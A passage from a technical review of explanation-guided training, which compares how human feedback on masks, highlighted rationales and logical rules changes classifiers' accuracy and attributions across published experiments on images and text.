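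Pesenti and colleagues showed three groups of participants the same pictures in different orders. The classifier's accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half of the session to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed at 60 for the third. The average score was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group. The clearest order effect was for wrong boxes on difficult pictures, where the overlap with the classifier's box was 0.19 for people who saw most of the errors early and 0.24 for the others. Early errors apparently made people a little more sceptical, but the groups did not differ in how they rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness.

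In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the classifier had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and the second session was identical for everyone. People who started with a poor classifier agreed with the "updated" one as often as the others did. The groups differed slightly in the accuracy of their corrections, but this may have been noise.

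Order therefore seems to be a minor source of error, and presenting explanations in random order would deal with most of it. The difficulty of the picture mattered far more. In the first experiment, the average score was 0.88 on easy pictures and 0.62 on difficult ones, so a feedback model with one error rate for all examples would overestimate the error rate on easy pictures and underestimate it on difficult ones.

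### A model of how annotators mark text

A feedback model can also describe the habits of the person giving the feedback. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) does this for people who labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that supported the label, which the paper calls rationales. These highlights mark what is relevant, whereas a feedback mask marks what is irrelevant. The annotators saw no output from the classifier, so the data are not used twice. In an earlier timing study, highlighting 5 to 11 phrases per review only doubled the labelling time.

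The classifier has one weight for each word, θ, and the annotator has a style, φ. The method looks for the values that maximise the product, over all reviews, of

p(y | x, θ) × p(r | x, y, θ, φ),

multiplied by a Gaussian prior on θ and φ. Here x is the review, y its label and r the sequence of highlighted and unhighlighted words. The second factor is the feedback model. Because it contains θ, the highlighting provides evidence about the word weights. It can do so even when a label is doubtful: two people may disagree about whether a mixed review is positive overall, and yet both highlight words that reveal the correct sign of a weight.

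The feedback model has two parts. One describes how strongly the annotator tends to highlight words that support the label and to avoid words that contradict it. Under the style fitted to the main annotator, the word "succeeds" in a positive review, with a weight of 0.13, had seven times the odds of being highlighted that a neutral word had. The other part describes the shape of highlighted passages, such as their usual length and whether they end at punctuation. This part explains why people highlight neutral words. Perhaps only one word in a six-word highlight matters, and the rest are there because the annotator prefers to mark whole phrases. The same must be true of image masks, since a person who draws a box around a coloured patch will include some skin.

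A flexible feedback model can account for people's feedback without changing the classifier. Zaidan and Eisner therefore deliberately left out any parameter for how often people highlight a particular word. A parameter for "great" would have predicted the highlighting better, but the model could then have accounted for the highlights on "great" without changing the word's weight in the classifier.

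With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the rationales raised accuracy from 70–73 per cent to 74–77 per cent. This was slightly better than an earlier method by the same researchers, which deleted the highlighted phrases from copies of a review and required the classifier to be less confident about the copies. When the researchers paired one person's highlighting with the style fitted to another, accuracy was up to four points lower, and in two of the twelve pairings the rationales no longer helped. Four points is only eight of the 200 test reviews, but the drop is consistent with annotators differing enough to need separate feedback models.

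Zaidan and Eisner's method also needed a correction that Bayes' rule does not provide. At first, accuracy fell noticeably because the highlighting outweighed the labels. A hundred reviews contain a hundred labels but about 74,000 words, each either highlighted or not. Zaidan and Eisner had to multiply the log-likelihood of the highlighting by a factor C, chosen on separate development data. C was typically between 1/300 and 1/50, which made the 74,000 marks count as much as 247 to 1,480 marks otherwise would. They describe the approach as "essentially Bayesian inference", but a correct likelihood would need no such factor. The need for one suggests that the feedback model was too simple and treated many marks that came from one decision as separate evidence. Bekkemoen and Langseth's method has the same weakness and no factor like C to correct for it.

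### Masks that cover the wrong region

Many recent image methods take their masks from another network because human masks are expensive. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies what happens when such masks are poor. Its masks mark the region that the classifier should use. One set comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects whether or not they are relevant to the task. Another comes from the masker, a small network that Hong, Chen and colleagues built and trained together with the classifier.

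In a preliminary test, they blurred everything outside the mask and gave the pictures to classifiers that had already been trained. An ordinary classifier's accuracy on VOC2007, a collection of photographs, was 85.4 per cent on the untouched photographs, 85.9 per cent with masks from the masker and 80.0 per cent with masks from SAM. SAM's masks were therefore poor, because they had hidden something useful, but the test does not show that training with them does harm.

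Hong and colleagues trained classifiers so that the classifiers' Grad-CAM heatmaps would match different masks, and compared the results. As a deliberately crude alternative, they used each pixel's brightness as its mask value. The averages below are over their eight datasets.

| Mask used in training | Average accuracy (%) | Datasets with higher accuracy than without masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | – |
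| SAM | 82.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4 | 4 of 8 |
| Learned masker | 84.2 | 6 of 8 |

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets compared with training without masks. On average they did no better than masks from pixel brightness, which does not indicate where the object is. These figures do not support the paper's claim that both kinds of mask improved on training without masks.

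Their theoretical analysis distinguishes two errors in a mask. A mask that lets in background leaves the classifier free to use it, so accuracy may fall when the background changes. A mask that cuts off part of the object removes information, which reduces accuracy even on familiar data. When feedback is treated as evidence, the second error can be more harmful. Failing to mark an irrelevant patch supplies no evidence and leaves the posterior unchanged, whereas marking part of the lesion as irrelevant supplies false evidence that the labels may be unable to correct.

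The learned masker needs no human, but it brings back the double use of data because it learns to highlight whatever makes the classifier confident in the correct label. In the skin archive, a patch makes the classifier confident that a lesion is benign, so the masker would probably mark the patch as relevant. The preprint version, *From Attribution to Action* (2025), tests the method on data from a different source than the training data, which should reveal such mistakes. The method had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 transfers between collections of photographs, but in only 1 of 12 transfers between locations in the other benchmark, Terra Incognita.

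Human masks can still improve on automatic ones. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that replacing its usual guide maps with human-labelled ones raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 39.0 to 45.4 per cent on one collection and from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent on another. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the quality of masks mattered more than their number, and masks on a fifth of the training examples were enough to reduce reliance on spurious features. On a limited budget, it is therefore probably better to have a few examples marked carefully than many marked quickly.

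### Belief change as a logical alternative

All these corrections need a number, such as an error rate, a copying rate or the factor C. Rago and Martinez, in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024), propose a framework that needs only a decision about which source takes priority. Belief change theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson founded in 1985, studies how a set of logical statements should change when a new statement contradicts it.

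They describe a classifier by two sets of rules. Data rules record the class of each known example, and explanation rules state general patterns that some explanation method has extracted. The person's feedback is one more rule. Suppose an explanation rule for the skin classifier is "if there is a patch, the lesion is benign", and a dermatologist replies "if the outline is irregular, the lesion is malignant". The two rules contradict each other for an irregular lesion beside a patch. Rago and Martinez distinguish three situations:

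| Stage of the model | Which rule takes priority | Possible result in the skin example |
|---|---|---|
| Development, with one trusted developer | The feedback | The old rule shrinks to "patch and regular outline: benign" |
| Evaluation, with a small group of experts | Neither | Either rule may shrink |
| Deployment, with many unknown users | The existing rules | The feedback shrinks to "irregular outline and no patch: malignant" |

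They then ask which of the theory's standard requirements, called postulates, suit each stage. "Success" requires the revised set to contain the feedback, which makes sense only during development. Weaker versions accept part of the feedback, or accept it only if it contradicts nothing. "Consistency" requires the revised rules not to contradict one another. "Relevance" allows an old rule to be removed only if it contributes to a contradiction, so the dermatologist's reply cannot delete an unrelated rule about darkness. "Uniformity" requires that if two replies conflict with the old rules in exactly the same way, the same old rules are kept after either reply.

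Accepting only part of a reply can leave an error uncorrected. In the last row of the table, the revised rules still classify a cancer beside a patch as benign, which is the error the dermatologist wanted to correct. Rago and Martinez warn that narrowing a rule can introduce bias, for example if the narrowed version covers only some ethnic groups.

Repetition has no effect in this framework. If the rules are consistent and already include the feedback, the postulates of relevance and inclusion (which forbids adding anything except the feedback) together imply that nothing changes. A person who repeats the model's explanation therefore does no harm. But because the framework does not track the amount of evidence, a second dermatologist who independently reaches the same conclusion as the first also changes nothing, whereas Bayes' rule would raise the odds by another factor of 4.5.

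The revision also changes only the rules that describe the classifier. The network makes the same predictions until someone retrains it, and Rago and Martinez suggest using the growing distance between the rules and the network as a signal that retraining is due. They had not yet built a revision procedure for any of the three stages, and they leave to future work feedback that consists of several rules or arrives continuously from different users.

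## When better explanations cost accuracy

Retraining a model on feedback can improve its explanations and lower its accuracy. Many papers call this a trade-off, but they don't all mean the same thing. "Accuracy" can mean accuracy on data where the spurious feature still correlates with the label or on a shifted test set, and "better explanations" can mean closer agreement with human masks or greater faithfulness. A gain on one of these four measures can come with a loss, no change, or a gain on another.

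### Four measures in the two-feature regression

The regression with two identical inputs is simple enough to work out all four. As before, the labels carry information of 10 and fit a total slope of exactly 1, and a person says that x₂ is irrelevant. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal again in the unshifted test, but independent with variance 1 each in the shifted test. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the average squared error beyond the noise is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² on unshifted data and (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² on shifted data.

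The last column of the table is for a person who is wrong because both true weights are 0.5.

| Feedback precision | Agreement with the mask | Unshifted error | Shifted error, feedback right | Shifted error, feedback wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Neither agreement nor unshifted error depends on whether the person is right, because the true weights add up to 1 in both cases. Only the shifted test separates good feedback from bad. Faithfulness is perfect in every row because the attributions are the weights of a linear model.

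The small rise in unshifted error comes from the prior, which pulls the total slope further below 1 when one weight supplies nearly all of it. With label information of 1,000 and feedback precision of 10, the unshifted error is less than a millionth. Even with information of 10, random noise in the labels would add 0.08 to 0.09 to each unshifted error. It would add slightly more without feedback, and this extra error cancels the difference.

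Removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy more when it carries information that the other features lack. Suppose a network that uses only the lesion correctly classifies 80 per cent of benign and 80 per cent of malignant photographs. In the skin archive, 46 per cent of the benign photographs contain a patch and none of the malignant ones do. A network that also classifies everything with a patch as benign would get 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.80, or 89 per cent, of the benign photographs right and still get 80 per cent of the malignant ones right. Feedback that stops the network from using the patch therefore lowers its accuracy on the archive's benign photographs by nine points, although it classifies lesions as well as before. In a clinic where patches appear beside 46 per cent of cancers too, the network that uses them would detect only 43 per cent of cancers instead of 80.

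Losing accuracy on the original distribution to gain it on shifted data is a trade-off that anyone who wants to use the model in the clinic should accept. It is more worrying if accuracy on shifted data falls as agreement rises, because that means the masks are wrong or the training method has damaged something else. Agreement can also rise while faithfulness falls, as happened when a prior on LIME's coefficients hid the patch from the dermatologist without changing any of the model's predictions.

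### How the posterior sets the exchange rate

The logarithms of the label term, the feedback term and the prior add up, so the posterior implies a rate at which it gives up fit to one for fit to another. In the two-feature regression, the MAP estimate minimises

(T/2)(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (τ/2)w₂² + (α/2)(w₁² + w₂²),

where T is the label information, τ the feedback precision and α the precision of the prior, so far equal to 1.

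With inputs of size 1, n labels with noise variance σ² give information of n/σ², and M independent replies with noise variance s² give a feedback precision of M/s². One reply therefore counts as much as σ²/s² labels from examples in which only x₂ varies. If σ² is 1 and s² is 0.1, one reply counts as much as ten labels. Assuming that s² is 0.01 makes the same reply count as much as a hundred, though the person who gave it is no more reliable. Counting 50 masks over the same patch as independent multiplies its weight by another 50, which is how highlighting outweighed the labels for Zaidan and Eisner.

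Labels from examples in which the two inputs are equal still have no effect on the ratio of w₁ to w₂. The ratio is 1 + τ/α, so it depends only on the feedback strength τ and the prior's precision α. At τ = 10, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the ratio from 11 to 2. The weight penalty, which most papers treat as a technical detail, can therefore matter as much as the feedback strength.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* found that neural networks trained on Decoy MNIST with most mask-based methods reached nearly the same accuracy whatever share of the training images had masks, as long as the weight penalty stayed at its tuned value. Accuracy fell quickly when the penalty moved away from that value. The paper suggests that in much earlier work the weight penalty may have controlled the reliance on spurious features more than the masks did. In the linear regression, a stronger weight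 penalty only weakens the feedback. In a deep network, it also smooths the function between training points. Heo and colleagues proved for Gaussian processes that a zero gradient at those points is useful only if the function is smooth between them. The best penalty for a deep network therefore has to balance the two effects.

### Choosing the feedback strength

Ross and colleagues set their penalty weight by hand so that the label term and the gradient term had similar magnitudes. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) applied the same rule to a gradient penalty on small pictures of geometric shapes. They chose a weight of 0.001, a million times smaller than the 1,000 that Ross and colleagues usually used. If the squared penalty is read as Gaussian noise in the feedback, a weight of 0.001 implies a standard deviation of 22, and a weight of 1,000 implies 0.022. The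 gradients of the two networks may differ in scale, but the rule would have given the same weights whether the annotator was careful or careless.

Networks that use the spurious feature score higher on ordinary validation data. On photographs from the skin archive, the network that uses patches scores nine points higher on benign lesions, so choosing the feedback strength by validation accuracy would set it at or near zero.

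Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, show how choosing training settings by classification performance weakens feedback. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film-review sentences, with a penalty when the attributions differed from the words people had highlighted, and chose the settings by performance on the same kind of sentences. With one attribution method, agreement with the highlighting hardly changed, and the penalty ended at 0.064, although training on the penalty alone brought it down to 0.032. Across 15 training runs, the classification score on these sentences also did not predict the score on longer film reviews from another collection.

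The usual Bayesian alternative needs no validation data. It chooses the setting with the highest marginal likelihood, p(D), the probability of the labels averaged over the prior. If we treat the reply "x₂ is irrelevant" as part of the prior in the two-feature regression, the prior variance of the total slope falls from 2 without feedback to 1 with certain feedback. If the best-fit slope is 1, the labels are 1.1 times as probable with certain feedback as without feedback. If it is 2, they are 1.7 times as probable without feedback as with certain feedback. We would get the same numbers if the person had named x₁. In this example the marginal likelihood depends on the size of the slope, which is not evidence of whether the person is right.

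If some labels can contradict the feedback, the marginal likelihood carries information about how accurate the feedback is. Sundin and colleagues could learn a little about their experts' accuracy from 51 patients, and Skinner and colleagues could discount random ratings from a language model, because in both cases the labels carried some information about individual variables. When a spurious feature fits every label, the labels no longer provide this information.

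Researchers could find the right feedback strength with shifted validation data. In the table, choosing the strength this way gives a precision of 100 when the feedback is right and no feedback when it is wrong. But someone who has labelled photographs of cancers beside patches can also train on them, and may then need fewer masks or none. Results that use such data to set the strength, including some by Dembinsky and colleagues and by Heo and colleagues, therefore show what a method can do under favourable conditions. Without shifted labels, the most direct evidence for the feedback strength is the annotator's error rate on explanations that researchers know to be right or wrong, because that rate does not depend on the labels.

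### Experiments with planted features

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, with five training runs each, on Decoy MNIST, a clothing version of it, and skin-lesion photographs. The table gives results for four of the methods. In each cell, the first figure is test accuracy and the second is how strongly Grad-CAM highlights the spurious region, both in per cent. The "reward" method, HINT, encourages the network to use regions that people marked as relevant.

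| Training method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9 / 38.7 | 58.3 / 34.8 | 88.4 / 35.2 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 / 13.3 | 89.4 / 24.2 | 88.1 / 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 / 1.5 | 78.6 / 4.6 | 88.4 / 0.9 |
| CAIPI's altered copies | 98.9 / 14.7 | 87.7 / 24.4 | 87.5 / 36.6 |
| Reward for relevant regions | 96.6 / 46.8 | 58.2 / 27.8 | 87.7 / 22.0 |

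On the digits and clothing, where the test sets were shifted, the penalty on input gradients restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without decoys (98.8 and 89.1 per cent). Feedback did not reduce accuracy there, since the masks were correct and the rest of the picture was enough to identify the digit or garment.

Methods with less Grad-CAM highlighting were not always more accurate. On the clothing images, the Grad-CAM penalty removed almost all the highlighting but recovered only two thirds of the lost accuracy, while the gradient penalty recovered all of it and left much more highlighting. With the reward method, accuracy on the digits rose by 18 points although Grad-CAM highlighted the square more than before, and on the clothing images the highlighting fell with no gain in accuracy.

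On the skin lesions, no method raised accuracy, but most reduced the highlighting of the patches. Friedrich and colleagues take this reduction as proof that the methods are useful. But they had no version of these photographs without patches, and flat accuracy on ordinary photographs could mean either that the network stopped using the patches without losing much accuracy or that it still uses them. After the revision, the network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a second possible spurious feature that nobody had marked. According to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, a known limitation of such training is that a network that stops using one spurious feature may come to rely more on another.

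Friedrich and colleagues also gave the methods arbitrary masks, which should neither help nor harm. A penalty on contextual decomposition, the attribution method of Rieger and colleagues, raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and by 18.2 with correct ones. The gain evidently did not depend on what the masks covered, so without this control a reader would have credited the feedback with an effect of the training procedure. A method based on influence functions (which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction) lost 37 points on the clothing with arbitrary masks. The gradient penalty came closer to the expected result, gaining 3.3 points on the digits with arbitrary masks, 19.6 with masks that covered only part of the square and 19.9 with correct ones.

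Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) report a loss of accuracy in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*. They added bright squares to pictures of clothing, either in a random corner or in the same corner for every picture of a class. They then compared two kinds of feedback with no feedback. "Spurious region" feedback marks the square, and "missing region" feedback marks the garment. They measured explanations by the Dice score, which is 1 when the highlighted area matches the marked area exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

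| Feedback | Accuracy (%), random corner | Accuracy (%), corner set by class | Overlap with the garment, random / by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.65 | 88.00 | 0.27 / 0.21 |
| Garment marked | 85.20 | 84.50 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Square marked | 85.53 | 86.21 | 0.65 / 0.70 |

Hagos and colleagues believe that the better explanations outweigh the slight loss in accuracy, but their experiment does not show what the feedback would gain on shifted data. The test pictures contain squares too, but the network without feedback did almost as well on them as the network of Friedrich and colleagues did when trained on clothing without squares. This suggests that the squares were not misleading, so the loss of two to four points was on unshifted data. Hagos and colleagues also say that their models beat an earlier Grad-CAM penalty that scored 78.6 per cent. That score is from the table in Friedrich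 and colleagues, whose squares were misleading, and the network without feedback beat it by more than the models with feedback did.

The overlap with the squares started low, at 0.05 and 0.04, and changed little. Even so, marking the square improved the overlap with the garment more than marking the garment did. This result favours asking people to mark spurious regions, although Hagos and colleagues trained only one network for each condition and generated all the feedback from known positions.

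### Accuracy for the worst-off group

An average can hide a trade-off between groups of examples, so *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports the accuracy of the worst group as well as the average over groups. The skin photographs form three groups: benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant. Because the average weights the groups equally, we can also calculate the mean accuracy of the two groups other than the worst.

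The paper's own method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient on the masked features anywhere in a region around each training example, instead of the gradient at the example itself. The function x − sin(2πx)/(2π) from earlier has a slope of zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but R4 would find its slope of 2 halfway between them if the region were wide enough. If the slope stays below δ throughout the region, changing the masked features by a distance ε within it changes the output by at most δε. The paper adds a term for curvature, based on the mistaken claim that small gradients imply small curvature, but the δε bound holds without it.

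Finding the largest gradient exactly is intractable for complex networks. One version of R4 tries random changes, another searches for the worst change step by step, and a third computes a guaranteed upper bound.

| Training method, skin lesions | Average over groups (%) | Worst group (%) | Mean of the other two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.0 | 51.7 | 97.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 63.0 | 77.3 |
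| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 83.3 | 70.9 | 89.5 |
| R4, random changes | 87.3 | 78.2 | 91.8 |
| R4, search | 85.7 | 66.7 | 95.2 |
| R4, guaranteed bound | 85.4 | 71.5 | 92.3 |

Every method raised the worst group's accuracy and lowered the mean accuracy of the other two. The gradient penalty raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 points but lowered the mean of the other two by 20. R4 with random changes raised the worst group's accuracy by 26 points and lowered the mean of the other two by about 5, so the average across all three groups rose, which hides the loss in the other two. The worst-group figures vary by 2 to 9 points between training runs, so the ranking of the R4 versions is uncertain.

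The paper also measured how much the gradients can vary when the features change, separately for masked and unmasked regions. On the skin photographs, the gradient penalty cut this figure from 0.42 to 0.002 in the masked regions, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 in the rest of the picture, so the network became insensitive to patches and lesions alike. On Decoy MNIST, the guaranteed version of R4 left the figure at 0.9 for the squares and 39 for everything else. The drop in accuracy on the skin lesions is therefore due at least as much to the penalty's effect outside the masked regions as to the loss of a useful cue.

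The same paper reports tests with deliberately flawed masks. Enlarged masks did the most harm, because they told the network to ignore relevant features as well. Displaced masks also reduced accuracy, especially when the spurious region was large, while masks that were too small did almost no harm. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a small number of coarse bounding boxes can work well against spurious features. This is compatible with the finding about enlarged masks if the boxes go around the object, because a loose box then only leaves some background unmarked, whereas a loose box around a coloured patch would mark part of the lesion as irrelevant.

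### When labels are scarce or the task is ordinary

Feedback can also raise accuracy on unshifted data when there are too few labels for a network to learn the right rule from them alone. Tao and Shokri trained networks on as few as ten pictures, each with a small marked area that was enough to justify the label. In one dataset, a "fox" had a triangular head and a "cat" a round one, and the mark covered the tip of the triangle or part of the arc.

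Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the whole network learns from the labels. In the second, the network receives a copy of the picture with everything outside the marked area blanked out, and one inserted layer learns to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the copy. Tao and Shokri separate the steps because the gradients of the label loss and the explanation loss may point in opposite directions and cancel. Under the Bayesian reading, a point where they cancel may be the compromise that the posterior implies. Alternating the steps replaces this compromise with one that depends on two learning rates, and Tao and Shokri raised the second rate tenfold when the data contained spurious features.

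After training on foxes and cats, the networks had to classify the heads alone, as triangles or circles. This test checks what the networks learned without relying on heatmaps.

| Training pictures | Labels only (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Alternating method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |
| 1,000, with one class nine times as common | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.5 |

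The advantage of the alternating method over labels alone shrinks from 18 points to 7 as the balanced training set grows, as we would expect if feedback and labels both supply evidence about the same rule. Networks trained on the same 50 pictures agreed with one another on 93 per cent of test pictures with the alternating method and 56 per cent with labels alone. The gradient penalty beat labels alone in two of the four rows, and Tao and Shokri report that it rarely did so on test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tried several learning rates for it and describe no similar search for the penalty. They argue that someone who already knows the spurious feature would do better to remove it from the data. That is often true of squares in a corner but rarely of patches that overlap a lesion.

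*Where Not to Learn*, from February 2026, reports gains with larger networks and ordinary photographs. Its attribution method divides a picture into 50 regions and ranks them by how much each adds to the prediction. If the top region lies outside the object people outlined, a penalty reduces its influence. A second penalty limits how much lower-ranked regions outside the object can add. Training applies these penalties only to examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently, which are the examples where training on labels alone would change the network least.

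On a benchmark of everyday photographs, the new method raised accuracy from 51.5 to 56.9 per cent for one network, from 60.8 to 65.5 for a second and from 55.0 to 55.9 for a third. The older gradient penalty changed their accuracy by +2.2, −0.5 and 0 points. The new method also increased the share of pictures in which the attribution pointed to the object, by 4 to 11 points across the three networks. The accuracy gains depend on a moderate penalty weight, because too large a weight reduced accuracy. When random noise was added to the pictures, the second network's gain fell from 4.8 points to 1.6 and the third's rose from 0.9 to 4.1. The paper reports no tests on data in which the background has become misleading.

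The paper also extends the method to a model that generates text. The model receives a phone screenshot and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then gives the position to click. The human masks are boxes around the correct buttons. Successful clicks rose from 84.6 to 89.2 per cent, and the attribution pointed to the right button in 86.2 per cent of cases, up from 81.5 per cent. All the published percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks. If that is its size, each gain amounts to three tasks, too few to establish an improvement.

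### Better attributions without different reasons

*Where Not to Learn*, like many other papers, scores its networks with the same attribution method it trains them on. This is risky because training can change what an attribution shows without changing what the model relies on. Ferreira and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to match human highlighting under one attribution method and examining them with others.

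Their classifier was a transformer, a network that represents each word as a list of numbers and mixes these representations in a series of layers. Attention weights determine how much each word's representation draws on the others. If feedback applies only to the top layer's attention, the lower layers can copy information from unmarked words into the positions of marked ones. The top layer can then attend only to the marked words, matching the feedback, while the prediction still depends on the rest of the sentence.

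Ferreira and colleagues looked for this using DecompX, which traces contributions through all the layers. Agreement in the table is the percentage chance that a highlighted word has a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one, so random attributions would score 50. "Rollout" combines the attention weights from every layer. A "penalty" includes the explanation term in the loss, while a "constraint" requires training to bring that term close to its lowest possible value. The last three columns give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

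| Training | Agreement, method used in training | Agreement, DecompX | Familiar sentences | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 (attention), 27.9 (rollout) | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, penalty | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Attention, constraint | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, penalty | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
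| Rollout, constraint | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

The attention penalty more than doubled agreement in the top layer but did not change the agreement measured with DecompX. A layer-by-layer comparison confirmed that nothing below the top layer had changed. The classifier still did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews, mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. A reader who saw only top-layer agreement and accuracy would have concluded that the classifier predicted better because its reasons had improved.

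When the constraint covered all the layers, the classifier relied more on the highlighted words, but its scores fell on every test set. With a third attribution method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, the constraint lowered the score on film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8, with large differences between runs.

This does not prove that relying on the right words harms a classifier. The test reviews come from different sources than the training sentences, but nobody had identified a spurious word in the training data that stopped being predictive in the tests. The highlighting may also have left out useful words. Forcing the model to ignore them would resemble the last column of the two-feature table, in which feedback removes a feature that belongs in the model. Ferreira and colleagues studied one pretrained network and one task, and suggest that a smaller increase in reliance, in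 selected layers, might work better.

In a text experiment with known spurious words, feedback did improve accuracy under shift. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in the test reviews. Training with labels only gave an average accuracy of 50.0 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 0.1 per cent. The gradient penalty raised these to 71.4 and 64.7 per cent. R4 with a search for the worst substitute words raised them to 86.8 and 83.0 per cent, although worst-group results varied widely between runs. These gains show that feedback changed the classifier's predictions as well as its attributions.

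Friedrich and colleagues partly answer the objection with their image experiments. Training on input gradients reduced the highlighting of the square in Decoy MNIST to zero under that method, from 38.7 to 13.3 per cent under Grad-CAM, and from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent under LIME. The improvement was largest under the method used in training, as one would expect if the network partly adapts to the measure, but it carried over to the others. LIME still highlighted the square considerably in a network whose accuracy had fully recovered, so a high figure under another method does not prove that the network still relies on the square.

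Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, propose revising a model through several attribution methods at once. This makes it harder to satisfy the target by changing only what one method displays, but several methods can miss the same problem. For example, input gradients and attributions that multiply each input by its gradient are both small where the output is locally flat. A bound on how far the output can move when the marked features change would fix this within the range it covers, but the guaranteed version of R4 works only for small networks and lost accuracy quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

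Behavioural tests avoid the problem because they do not rely on attributions. They change the input, for example by pasting patches beside cancers, swapping "spielberg" for "jonah" or showing a fox's head without its body, and check whether the prediction depends on the feature in question. Attributions and behavioural tests can give very different results. The penalties that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, for example, raised agreement far more than they raised accuracy on shifted data.
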